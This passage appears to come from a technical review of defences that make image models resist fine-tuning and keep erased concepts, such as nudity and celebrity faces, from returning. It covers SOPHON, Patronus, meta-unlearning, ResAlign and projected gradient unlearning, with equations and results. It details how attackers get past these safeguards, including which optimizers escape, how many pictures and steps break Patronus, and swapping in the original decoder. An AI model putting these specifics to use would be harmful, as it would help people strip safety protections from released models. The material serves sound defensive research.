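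Written as an optimization problem, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A,\; \phi \sim \Phi}\; L\big(\phi(f_\theta)(x)\big) \;+\; \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\, L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $D_A$ is the restricted data and $D_S$ is the original data. $\phi$ is a complete fine-tuning procedure. The defender draws it from $\Phi$, a collection of procedures an attacker might use. The first term rewards a high loss on restricted data after fine-tuning. The second penalizes a high loss on original data before fine-tuning, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them.

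IMMA's program lacks this second term, but the term protects only the original task. SOPHON's formula doesn't require the model to remain trainable on new harmless tasks, so benign customization isn't among the method's goals.

### Two alternating loops

No formula gives the result of fine-tuning in advance, so SOPHON simulates it. The suppression loop copies the current model and randomly chooses the attacker's settings. The learning rate is one of five values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, the batch size is one of five values from 50 to 250, and the attacker either keeps the model's last layer or replaces it with a new one. The copy then takes 50 fine-tuning steps on restricted data. After each step, the loop measures how well the copy does on other pictures from the same domain. It uses the sum of these 50 measurements to update the original weights, then discards the copy.

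The reinforcement loop then takes one step of ordinary training on the original data. The default setup alternates the two loops 800 times and simulates one attacker on each of three Nvidia A100 processors, for a total of 120,000 simulated attack steps.

Each simulated attack is nevertheless short. Deng and colleagues use 50 steps to approximate an attacker who trains to convergence, but the attackers in their main classification tests train for 5,000.

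The update from the suppression loop also involves a shortcut. Suppose the attacker takes a single gradient step of size $a$ on a loss $\ell$ and arrives at $\theta' = \theta - a\nabla \ell(\theta)$. If $L$ is the defender's measurement at that point, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the starting weights:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta') = \big(I - a\,\nabla^2 \ell(\theta)\big)\, \nabla_{\theta'} L(\theta')$$

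The matrix in brackets describes how a small change in the starting weights changes the weights the attacker reaches. Fifty steps give a product of 50 such matrices, each containing second derivatives that take a lot of computation. The first-order approximation replaces this product with the identity matrix $I$, so the defender computes the gradient at the weights the attacker has reached and applies it unchanged to the starting weights.

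This saves a lot of computation, but the update no longer accounts for how a different starting point would redirect the attacker's training. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the method less accurate.

### Why raising the loss diverges

The suppression loss can be the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. IMMA uses this approach, since its outer step raises the diffusion loss. Deng and colleagues found that training with this loss and 50 simulated steps tends to break down because of the loss's gradient.

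Take one component of the noise in a diffusion model, with true value $\epsilon$ and prediction $\hat\epsilon$. The squared error and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = (\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{MSE}}}{\partial \hat\epsilon} = 2(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)$$

In normal training, the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, so the steps get smaller and training settles. When a defender raises the loss instead, the gradient grows with the error. If training could adjust the prediction directly with a step size of 0.1, each step would multiply the error by 1.2, and after 50 steps it would be about 9,100 times as large. Real training changes the prediction only indirectly, through the weights, and SOPHON's optimizer rescales the gradients, but the loss still has no maximum where training could settle. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, the loss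 jumps abruptly or becomes NaN (not a number).

Their replacement, which they call the denial-of-service loss, trains the model to predict zero noise whenever it sees restricted data:

$$L_{\text{DoS}} = \hat\epsilon^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DoS}}}{\partial \hat\epsilon} = 2\hat\epsilon$$

The defender lowers this loss, so with the same step size each step multiplies the prediction by 0.8. The gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches zero, and training converges there. A denoiser that predicts zero noise removes none, so it can't turn noise into a picture.

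Each component of the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an expected ordinary loss of $\mathbb{E}[(0-\epsilon)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2] = 1$. A loss near 1 therefore means that the model is doing no denoising.

Classifiers have a similar problem. The usual cross-entropy loss has the gradient $\hat y_i - y_i$ with respect to the network's raw score for category $i$, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. As the defender pushes the correct category's probability towards zero, its gradient approaches −1 and stays there, so the scores keep changing. Deng and colleagues propose two replacements. Inverse cross-entropy, $-\log(1-\hat y)$ for the correct category, has the gradient $\hat y$ with respect to that category's score, so the gradient approaches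 zero as the probability does. The other loss pulls all $C$ probabilities towards $1/C$ and has the gradient $\hat y_i - 1/C$.

The choice of loss affects what the model can still learn. Inverse cross-entropy uses the labels, so a defender could block a model from recognizing race in photographs of faces but leave it able to recognize gender. The uniform loss uses only the pictures and blocks every classification of them. Deng and colleagues saw no instability in more than 200 runs with the two losses. Non-transferable learning handles instability more crudely, with a cap that switches off the gradient once the product is large enough. In their survey, Hong and colleagues conclude that methods with a fixed target, such as SOPHON's, converge better than methods that maximize an error.

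### Image classification

For the main classification test, Deng and colleagues used the same classifier as in their attack on non-transferable learning, again with CIFAR-10 as the restricted dataset. They fine-tuned the classifier in three ways, for 20 epochs each. The table gives the final accuracy in percent; guessing would score 10%.

| Starting weights | Original task, before attack | CIFAR-10, train all layers | CIFAR-10, replace last layer and train only that | CIFAR-10, replace last layer and train all |
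|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (from scratch) | – | 62.7 | – | – |
| Original model | 99.6 | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

SOPHON met its goal against these attacks by a wide margin. An attacker who trained all layers of the protected model reached 15.2% accuracy, but would have reached 62.7% by starting from scratch. The protection lowered accuracy on the original task by 3.4 percentage points, which raised the number of mistakes on the 500 test pictures from two to 19.

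The results were similar for four other restricted datasets and four other network designs. Accuracy after 20 epochs never exceeded 20%. On photographs of house numbers, it was exactly 19.6% at every measurement in all five runs, as though the model gave every picture the same answer.

These other tests also show that this kind of protection is only useful where pretraining gives the attacker a real advantage over training from scratch. On handwritten digits, fine-tuning the original model gave 99.0% accuracy and training from scratch gave 98.4%. SOPHON held the fine-tuned model to 11.8%, but an attacker who switched to training from scratch would have lost only 0.6 points. For ResNet-18, one of the smaller networks, training from scratch on CIFAR-10 did slightly better than fine-tuning the original (72.1% against 71.5%), so pretraining gave the attacker no advantage for SOPHON to remove.

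### Generating faces

For generation, Deng and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The restricted data, which the model was meant to resist learning, were photographs of celebrities' faces. They describe splitting each restricted training set equally between defender and attacker, which would give the attacker about 80,000 faces. The attacker fine-tuned all weights for 20 epochs.

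The SOPHON-protected model's loss on faces started at 0.990, almost the same as for a model that always predicts zero. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning it was 0.705, while a model trained from scratch for 20 epochs reached 0.479. A second collection of faces gave a similar result. In the sample pictures, the protected model could hardly remove noise from a face even after fine-tuning. On the original CIFAR-100 pictures, protection raised the loss by about 5%, from 0.478 to 0.500.

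However, the protected model's loss was still falling when the test stopped. It was 0.892 after five epochs, 0.750 after 15 and 0.705 after 20. By then, it had fallen 56% of the way from its starting value to the from-scratch result. At the pace of the last five epochs, reaching that result would have taken about 25 more epochs, though progress might have slowed. The experiment therefore shows a long delay, but not whether the attacker would eventually have matched or beaten training from scratch.

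The unprotected model's loss on faces was 0.477 before any fine-tuning, slightly lower than the new model's loss after 20 epochs. The unprotected model could already denoise faces about as well as the pictures it was trained on. SOPHON removed that ability and made it slow to recover, so the test resembles relearning after concept erasure more than teaching a model something new.

### Changing the attack

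The main classification attack used Momentum as its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The outcome changed when Deng and colleagues replaced Momentum. They tried five optimizers on CIFAR-10, then ran three of the attacks for another 30 epochs because accuracy was still rising.

| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Original model, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
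|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

With Adadelta and Adam, the attacker ended up more than 12 points above what training from scratch had achieved in 20 epochs. The Adagrad result had a standard deviation of 32 points between runs, which suggests that some runs escaped and others stayed stuck.

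The difference between the optimizers probably comes from how they treat small gradients. Deng and colleagues describe the protected model as trapped in a local optimum that is hard to leave. If the loss is nearly flat there, Momentum and Nesterov barely change the weights, because their steps shrink with the gradient. The other three rescale their steps according to the size of past gradients, so even a small gradient can produce a step of normal size.

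SOPHON's own simulation also uses Adam, so the defense was prepared for this optimizer, but only for much shorter attacks. Accuracy under Adam was still 10.0% after ten epochs (2,500 steps, or 50 times the length of a simulated attack), then rose to 23.2% after 15 epochs and 50.2% after 20.

Deng and colleagues point out that the attacker needed about ten times the effort of training from scratch, 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four. Strictly speaking, SOPHON still meets its goal of making fine-tuning take at least as much effort. But the attacker also gets a better classifier than training from scratch would give, and 50 epochs isn't much of an obstacle for a network and images of this size. The reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the paper, also said that any gain over training from scratch is a partial success for the attacker.

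The tests on learning rates and batch sizes look more favourable. Across five batch sizes, accuracy after 20 epochs stayed between 8.1% and 9.9%. Accuracy was 8.9% at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 10.0% at $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-2}$, the protected model reached 39.2% and the original 41.9%, but both figures varied by more than 30 points between runs, so they are weak evidence. These tests used Momentum by default, so they varied the settings of a weak attack. Deng and colleagues don't report the same range of settings for Adam.

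At the two lowest learning rates, the protected model's accuracy was about 1%, whereas guessing would score 10%. A model can be wrong that often only if it detects something about the right category and picks another. The network had evidently kept useful information about the pictures, which may be why a persistent attacker could do better than training from scratch. Henderson and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem with their two-answer task.

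An independent test of SOPHON gave much worse results. Hong and colleagues applied five protection methods to a VGG-13 classifier, using CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset, STL-10, with one as the source domain and the other as the restricted domain. Their attacker had only 10% of the training data and up to 50 epochs. Fine-tuning raised the SOPHON-protected model's accuracy in the restricted domain from 24.8% to 72.9%, while an unprotected model scored 65.7% there without any fine-tuning. SOPHON also reduced accuracy in the source domain to 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training.

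These conditions were hard for SOPHON. The two collections share nine of their ten categories, so the model had to recognize a truck in one and fail to recognize it in the other. Hong and colleagues also limited protective training to 50 epochs, though they noted that SOPHON needs an extremely large number. The poor source accuracy suggests that training hadn't yet reached a good balance. Even so, the test shows that the figures in the original paper don't necessarily hold for a different network and pair of datasets.

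Attackers didn't need labels. Hong and colleagues tried methods that adapt a model to unlabelled pictures, and the most effective one raised a SOPHON-protected model's accuracy in the restricted domain to 56.7%.

### From a small diffusion model to Stable Diffusion

SOPHON's face experiment differs from an attack on a text-to-image model in important ways. The small diffusion model receives a noisy picture and a time step, but no caption, and it has to block one whole collection of pictures while keeping another. A developer of a text-to-image model may need to block one woman's face while keeping everybody else's, and the attacker will teach the model a new word for her. SOPHON's attacker also had tens of thousands of pictures, whereas an attacker with DreamBooth has a handful, so the face test is more demanding in that respect.

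The comparison with training from scratch also means something different for Stable Diffusion than for a small face model. Anyone with one good graphics card can train the face model from scratch, but training a replacement for Stable Diffusion is far beyond most attackers. A method that made fine-tuning equally expensive would therefore give almost complete protection against them if they had no other released models to use. SOPHON's results give no reason to expect protection on that scale, but they do support the narrower conclusion that a diffusion model can resist thousands of fine-tuning steps after a defence that simulated only 50 at a time. The paper tests LoRA, the usual method for customizing image models, only in a preliminary experiment on the classifier, and gives no figures for it.

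Some of the same researchers later helped adapt the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Patronus*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) write that earlier non-fine-tunable methods "cannot be readily applied" to text-to-image models, which have several components and far more prior knowledge. Patronus protects two components against sexual images. It trains the decoder, which turns finished latents into pictures, to produce a blank for unsafe latents. It also trains the denoiser to predict zero noise for unsafe pictures, as SOPHON does. Both components are then trained with a version of SOPHON's loop that uses the first-order approximation and simulates 20 steps by attackers using either Adam or a simpler optimizer. A second loss preserves performance on harmless pictures, and the algorithm recalculates the balance between the two losses at every update.

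In the main test, an attacker fine-tuned the denoiser on 200 captioned sexual pictures. Li, Pang and colleagues then measured how well the generated pictures matched sexual prompts, using a CLIP score on which a black image gets about 15. A model treated with ESD scored 32.5 after one step of fine-tuning. Patronus stayed around 17.5 throughout.

This comparison doesn't show that the denoiser resisted fine-tuning. The attacker left Patronus's decoder in place, and it would blank out unsafe latents even if the denoiser had relearned how to produce them. ESD has no such decoder. An attacker could replace Patronus's decoder with the original, which anyone can download.

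Li, Pang and colleagues did test that case, with the original decoder and 3,000 captioned images. Under two of the five optimizers, Adam and RMSprop, the protected denoiser's loss came close to the original model's. They count this as successful resistance because the loss stayed slightly higher and, by their account, the model still couldn't generate unsafe images. But their main evidence here is loss curves, and a small gap in average loss is weak evidence that a model can't generate certain images. Attacks using LoRA were much less effective, with a training loss that stayed above 1 at every rank from 8 to 256, no better than always predicting zero.

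The decoder shows a similar pattern. When the attacker fine-tuned it with Adam, its loss fell from 0.098 after ten steps to 0.019 after 50, the last step reported. That was still well above the original decoder's loss of about 0.003, but the loss had nearly halved in the last ten steps.

Li, Pang and colleagues also found that attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 steps couldn't break the full Patronus system. Beyond this, the model began to produce unsafe images occasionally. ESD and another safety method, SafeGen, had failed with 200 pictures and fewer than 20 steps, so an attack on Patronus needs about ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation. The barrier is still low, since 500 steps is only about half an ordinary DreamBooth run. It would be hard to find 2,000 pictures of a private person's face, but not 2,000 pornographic pictures, and pornography is what Patronus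 is meant to block.

Patronus seems to have done little harm to ordinary images. Its FID score, which compares the overall distribution of generated pictures with that of real ones, was 23.6, against 23.4 for the original model (lower is better). But Patronus's stated goals, like SOPHON's, don't include benign customization. The altered decoder, the altered denoiser or both could interfere with fine-tuning on beach photographs or life drawings, and FID doesn't measure how often that would happen.

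## 2024–2026: erasure meant to survive later training

The attackers in the tests of IMMA, SOPHON and Patronus all wanted the forbidden pictures. From 2024 on, several research groups found that an erased concept can also come back when a user fine-tunes on harmless, unrelated pictures. Such a user may not know that the developer erased anything.

A model whose erasure survives harmless fine-tuning may still relearn the erased concept when an attacker fine-tunes it. Harmless fine-tuning has another purpose and may disturb the erasure as a side effect, whereas an attacker trains the model specifically to restore the concept.

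### Erased celebrities return after training on other celebrities

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the erased models on pictures that left out the erased concept. The concepts were 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. Fine-tuning usually took 1,000 steps of LoRA. For the celebrity task, they trained on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Elizabeth Taylor and Jimmy Carter. For the object task, they used about 40 pictures of things like trout, bees and roses.

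They then prompted the models for the erased concepts and used automatic classifiers to check whether the images showed them. The table gives the percentage of images that did, before and after fine-tuning.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 | 0.0 → 36.7 |
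| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 | 0.0 → 13.3 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

EraseDiff is the clearest case of erased concepts returning. It had removed the celebrities and objects almost perfectly, but harmless training brought most of them back. Some of the other figures are poor evidence of whether concepts return, because the erasure had failed in the first place. For example, SalUn's model still drew the "erased" objects in 83.1% of pictures before any fine-tuning.

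Suriyakumar and colleagues call the training pictures unrelated, but that description fits the celebrity test poorly. Training on ten famous faces with their names gives the model practice at matching a face to a famous name, the same skill that erasure suppressed for the other hundred celebrities. The object test is more convincing, since trout, bees and roses have little in common with cars and ships.

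Erased concepts can also return quickly. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 fine-tuning steps partly reversed the erasure. Erased concepts sometimes appeared even when the prompt didn't ask for them, as when a prompt for an airplane produced a car, but this happened on fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method.

UCE held up far better than the rest. It calculates new values for the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ directly, without training the model, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a general phrase like "a person". After LoRA brought nothing back, Suriyakumar and colleagues tried full fine-tuning, which restored almost no celebrities. They suspect this is because the edit is so narrow. But UCE depends on the concept being tied to particular words. It had hardly removed unsafe content to begin with, so its stability on that task doesn't show that its erasure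 lasts.

### Why would trout bring back cars?

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, a single matrix that predicts the noise. Suppose erasure has removed everything the matrix does in a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, and later fine-tuning pushes it in a set of directions $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap, part of the push is in the erased directions. Where the loss is nearly flat, even a weak push can move the matrix a long way.

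They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable, but their formula proves less. It measures overlap by the smallest eigenvalue of $P_\mathcal{S} P_\mathcal{C} P_\mathcal{S}$, where $P_\mathcal{S}$ and $P_\mathcal{C}$ project onto the two sets of directions. This eigenvalue is zero if $\mathcal{S}$ contains even one direction at right angles to $\mathcal{C}$, so the guaranteed minimum return is also zero. The account is plausible for real models but remains a conjecture.

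Image classifiers, like diffusion models, can recover erased knowledge when fine-tuned. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) took classifiers that had supposedly forgotten certain training examples and fine-tuned them on only the examples they were meant to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100%.

Like harmless fine-tuning, a later deletion can bring back what a model had forgotten. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed 300 training photographs, one after another, from a model that generates faces. With EraseDiff, 53.9% of the photographs that the model had at first forgotten were back by the end. With SISS, a method designed for single pictures, the figure was 7.9%. Kim and colleagues lowered it to 3.1% by also deleting, for each photograph, slightly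 altered versions that the model could still denoise easily. The experiment tested single pictures rather than concepts, but a developer who keeps receiving removal requests would face the same problem.

### Meta-unlearning: making relearning destructive

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang et al., 2024) addresses deliberate relearning. An attacker can reteach a model nudity by building on related concepts that erasure left intact, such as "skin" and "woman". Meta-unlearning trains the model so that reteaching it nudity damages those related concepts.

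Each round of training begins with a simulated attack. The algorithm copies the current weights $\theta$ and takes one or more fine-tuning steps on pictures of the erased concept, $D_{\text{FT}}$, which gives the attacked weights $\theta^{\text{FT}}$. It then updates $\theta$ to lower an ordinary erasure loss, such as ESD's, together with a second loss. (For erasure methods like UCE that calculate their edit directly, the second loss comes in a separate stage afterwards.) With $L$ as the usual diffusion loss and $D_{\text{ret}}$ as a set of harmless pictures, the second loss is

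$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L(\theta^{\text{FT}}; D_{\text{FT}}) - \zeta\left[L(\theta^{\text{FT}}; D_{\text{ret}}) - L(\theta; D_{\text{ret}})\right]$$

The first term, like IMMA's objective, rewards a high loss on harmful pictures after the attack. The bracketed term measures the damage the attack does to harmless pictures. The algorithm rewards this damage too, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly.

The effect is easier to see for an attack of one small step. Write $g_h$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the loss on harmful and retained pictures, and $\tau$ for the size of the step. Then

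$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L(\theta; D_{\text{FT}}) + \tau \lVert g_h \rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\, g_h^{\top} g_r$$

A small $\lVert g_h \rVert^2$ slows the attacker down because it makes each step smaller. If $g_h^{\top} g_r$ is negative, each attack step also raises the loss on harmless pictures. For example, if $g_h = (2, 1)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$, the product is 3, and an attack step of size 0.01 lowers the loss on harmless pictures by about 0.03. If training changes $g_r$ to $(-1, 1)$, the product is −1, and the same step raises that loss by about 0.01. The model then gets worse at drawing harmless pictures of women as the attacker trains it to draw naked women.

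Gao and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six variants of existing erasure methods. Stable Diffusion generated the defender's pictures, and FLUX.1 generated the attacker's. This is a fairer test than IMMA's, which used one model for both. One attacker trained on pictures from a single prompt for a naked woman, and another trained on pictures from five such prompts. A benign user trained on pictures of a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree. The nudity score is the percentage of pictures generated from sexual prompts in which a detector found nudity. The original model scored 97.2%. The table averages the scores over the six variants.

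| Fine-tuning | Erasure alone | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Benign pictures, 300 steps | 14.8 | 5.0 |
| Nude pictures, one prompt, 50 steps | 29.5 | 9.6 |
| Nude pictures, one prompt, 300 steps | 47.2 | 32.3 |
| Nude pictures, five prompts, 50 steps | 27.3 | 11.0 |
| Nude pictures, five prompts, 300 steps | 39.6 | 28.9 |

Meta-unlearning mostly delays the attacker. With five prompts, it cut the nudity score by 60% after 50 fine-tuning steps, but only by 27% after 300. Part of the remaining gap comes from these models starting with less nudity, not from resistance to training. The two columns in the last row differ by 10.7 points, and 5.6 of those were there before the attack.

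Benign training raised the score by 8.2 points without meta-unlearning and by 4.1 with it. It therefore restored nudity much less than it restored celebrities erased with ESD, perhaps because dogs and desks resemble nudity less than one famous face resembles another.

UCE's stability didn't extend to deliberate relearning. Without meta-unlearning, its nudity score rose from 16.9% to 57.8% after 300 fine-tuning steps on the one-prompt pictures, the second-highest result of the six. Nudity is harder for UCE to erase than a celebrity's name, but its score was only 26.8% after 300 benign steps.

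The variants differ a good deal, and each score seems to rest on only 142 pictures, so a gap of a few points means little. Gao and colleagues also used a single learning rate for all their attacks. Switching the optimizer between plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam made almost no difference in the case they report. They also report that the larger model SDXL didn't relearn two cartoon characters and two painters' styles in 100 steps, but their only evidence for this is sample pictures.

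Simulating a longer attack didn't help. Increasing the number of simulated steps from one to five raised the nudity score after a real attack from 26.8% to 32.4%. Henderson and colleagues had found that simulating more steps did help with their language model.

### What happens to "woman"

Before any fine-tuning, meta-unlearning did little harm to the models' normal performance. FID, a measure of image quality, worsened by at most 1.6 points and improved for two of the six variants. Ordinary prompts still seemed to work, judging by sample pictures.

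The intended damage appears once somebody trains the model on nudity. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one model on nude pictures for 12 steps and prompted it with "woman" during training. After the first step, the picture had no human features. Women reappeared over the following steps, though the quality stayed low. This is a single example, but it fits the scores in the table, where the defence is strongest at the start and then weakens. It also suggests that an attacker can repair the related concepts by continuing to train.

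Benign fine-tuning might also trigger this damage, because the loss is computed from images and doesn't account for the user's intent. A user who fine-tunes on swimwear photographs or life drawings may produce gradients much like the attacker's and lose "woman" as a result. None of the five subjects in the benign test is a person, so the effect on customization is unknown for artists who work with the human figure.

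### ResAlign: estimating where fine-tuning will end

ResAlign puts accidental return first. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, argue that ordinary erasure makes a model safe only at one exact setting of its weights, while settings close by may still be unsafe. Even harmless training can then carry the model into one of them. Their objective is

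$$\min_\theta\; L_h(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[L_h(\theta^{\text{FT}}) - L_h(\theta)\right]$$

$L_h$ measures harm as the negative diffusion loss on sexual images, so lowering it makes the model worse at generating them. $R$ keeps the model's noise predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. The term in brackets is the harm that fine-tuning brings back.

To lower the last term, the defender has to know how a change in the released weights $\theta$ would alter the weights $\theta^{\text{FT}}$ that a user ends up with. SOPHON's first-order approximation assumes that such a change carries over unchanged. Li, Gu and colleagues use a better one. Users normally train for a short time and stay close to where they started, so ResAlign treats fine-tuning as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying near $\theta$:

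$$\theta^{\text{FT}} \approx \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

This is the problem behind what mathematicians call a Moreau envelope. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives $\theta^{\text{FT}} = \theta - \nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta^{\text{FT}})$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ shows that a small change in the start reaches the end multiplied by $(I + H)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{FT}}$ at $\theta^{\text{FT}}$. If $b$ is the gradient of the harm at $\theta^{\text{FT}}$, the gradient $x$ that the defender needs solves

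$$(I + H)\,x = b$$

The matrix is far too large to invert, so the algorithm starts from $x_0 = 0$ and repeats $x_{k+1} = b - Hx_k$. With a single weight, $H = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the exact answer is $1/1.5 \approx 0.667$. The repetition gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, so five rounds already come close. SOPHON's shortcut amounts to stopping at the first value. (The repetition settles down only if the curvature is smaller than 1 in every direction. Li, Gu and colleagues report that five rounds were enough in practice.)

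ResAlign's estimate depends on which fine-tuning the defender simulates, so the method draws the simulated user's data and settings at random in every round. Each simulated run lasts 5 to 30 steps and uses one of three learning rates, one of two optimizers, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Immunizing a model takes about an hour on one GPU.

Varying the simulated fine-tuning reduced harmful output more than the gradient estimate did. Without simulated fine-tuning, the model produced harmful pictures for 22.7% of sexual prompts after benign training. Adding the gradient estimate with one fixed simulation lowered this to 18.3%. Varying the simulated data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well lowered it to 1.9%.

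### How much comes back under ResAlign

The main test used full fine-tuning for 200 steps on ordinary pictures from either DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB. The table shows how often, in percent, a nudity detector flagged pictures generated from sexual prompts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0 | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
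| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to get around erasure, lost most of its effect after 200 steps of fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. ResAlign did much better than the others, but its 6.9% is about what ESD's model produced before fine-tuning. ResAlign's advantage was smaller on another set of prompts judged by another classifier, where the rates after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB were 5.5% for ResAlign and 8.2% for ESD, against 18.5% for the original model.

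ResAlign remained effective in conditions its simulation hadn't covered. After training with SVDiff and CustomDiffusion, two customization methods not used in the simulation, at most 0.5% of pictures were harmful. With learning rates up to ten times higher than any in the simulation, the share of harmful pictures stayed at or below 5.9% on both collections.

Li, Gu and colleagues also tested benign customization directly, which had not been done for IMMA, by comparing how well the protected and original models learned harmless subjects. The loss, measured by SGR on DINO, was 1.8% for a dog taught with DreamBooth, 2.9% for faces taught with SVDiff and 4.8% for Pokémon taught with LoRA. For painting styles taught with CustomDiffusion, the protected model did slightly better than the original. These losses are small, but FID rose from 16.9 to 18.2, about as much as with AdvUnlearn.

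The evidence on harmful data is weaker. Li, Gu and colleagues mixed sexual pictures into the training sets in varying proportions. When these pictures made up 20% or more of a set, models treated with most methods other than ResAlign produced harmful pictures at close to the original model's rate. ResAlign's rate stayed well below theirs, but it also rose as the proportion increased.

ResAlign's own theory points to the same difference. The paper shows that if fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction, the method's extra term favours weights around which the harm changes little. With respect to nudity, the direction may be roughly random when the model trains on pictures of dogs, but not when it trains on nude pictures, because every step then follows the direction in which it learns nudity fastest.

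### Projected gradient unlearning

Meta-unlearning and ResAlign both imitate later training. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do without the imitation. Their method hardens a model that has already been through erasure:

1. Choose "retain concepts" that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include a ping-pong ball, a pearl, a marble and an egg.
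2. Run prompts for these concepts through the denoiser and record the vector $r$ that enters each layer.
3. For each layer, add up the matrices $r^{\top} r$ to get a matrix $C$, whose eigenvectors are the directions in which these inputs vary. Keep the largest ones until they account for a share $\gamma$ of the total.
4. Build the matrix $P$ that projects onto the kept directions.
5. Train for 100 more steps. For ESD models, the loss is ESD's own erasure loss. For others, it is the ordinary diffusion loss on the retain concepts.
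6. Before each step, replace the gradient $g$ with $g - gP$, which removes its part in the kept directions.

A layer with two inputs and one output is enough to see the projection at work. Let the recorded inputs be $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 18, along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, and 2, along $(1, -1)$. The diagonal alone accounts for 18/20, or 90%, of the total, so with $\gamma = 0.7$ the method keeps only that direction:

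$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the erasure loss has the gradient $g = (4, 2)$. Then $gP = (3, 3)$, and subtracting it leaves $(1, -1)$. A step of size 0.1 changes the layer's two weights by $(-0.1, +0.1)$. The output for the retained picture, $(3, 3)$, changes by $-0.3 + 0.3 = 0$, while the output for $(1, -1)$ changes by −0.2. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the method would have to keep both directions, so the remaining gradient would be zero and the hardening would have no effect.

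### Who has to apply the projection?

The developer applies the projection in steps 5 and 6, before release. Yet Aladawi and colleagues describe projecting the later fine-tuning as well, and write of a guarantee that it "cannot undo the achieved erasure". The mathematics doesn't support this guarantee, because the matrix $P$ isn't part of the released model and a user's training software will follow the full gradient. In the example, an ordinary step along $(4, 2)$ changes the weights by $(-0.4, -0.2)$ and the output for $(3, 3)$ by −1.8. The projection does guarantee that the *developer's* hardening leaves the outputs for certain harmless inputs unchanged.

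A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could apply the projection to that training as well, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), which studies the return of suppressed concepts in fine-tuned image models, notes that it is hard to make users follow a particular algorithm once they have the weights.

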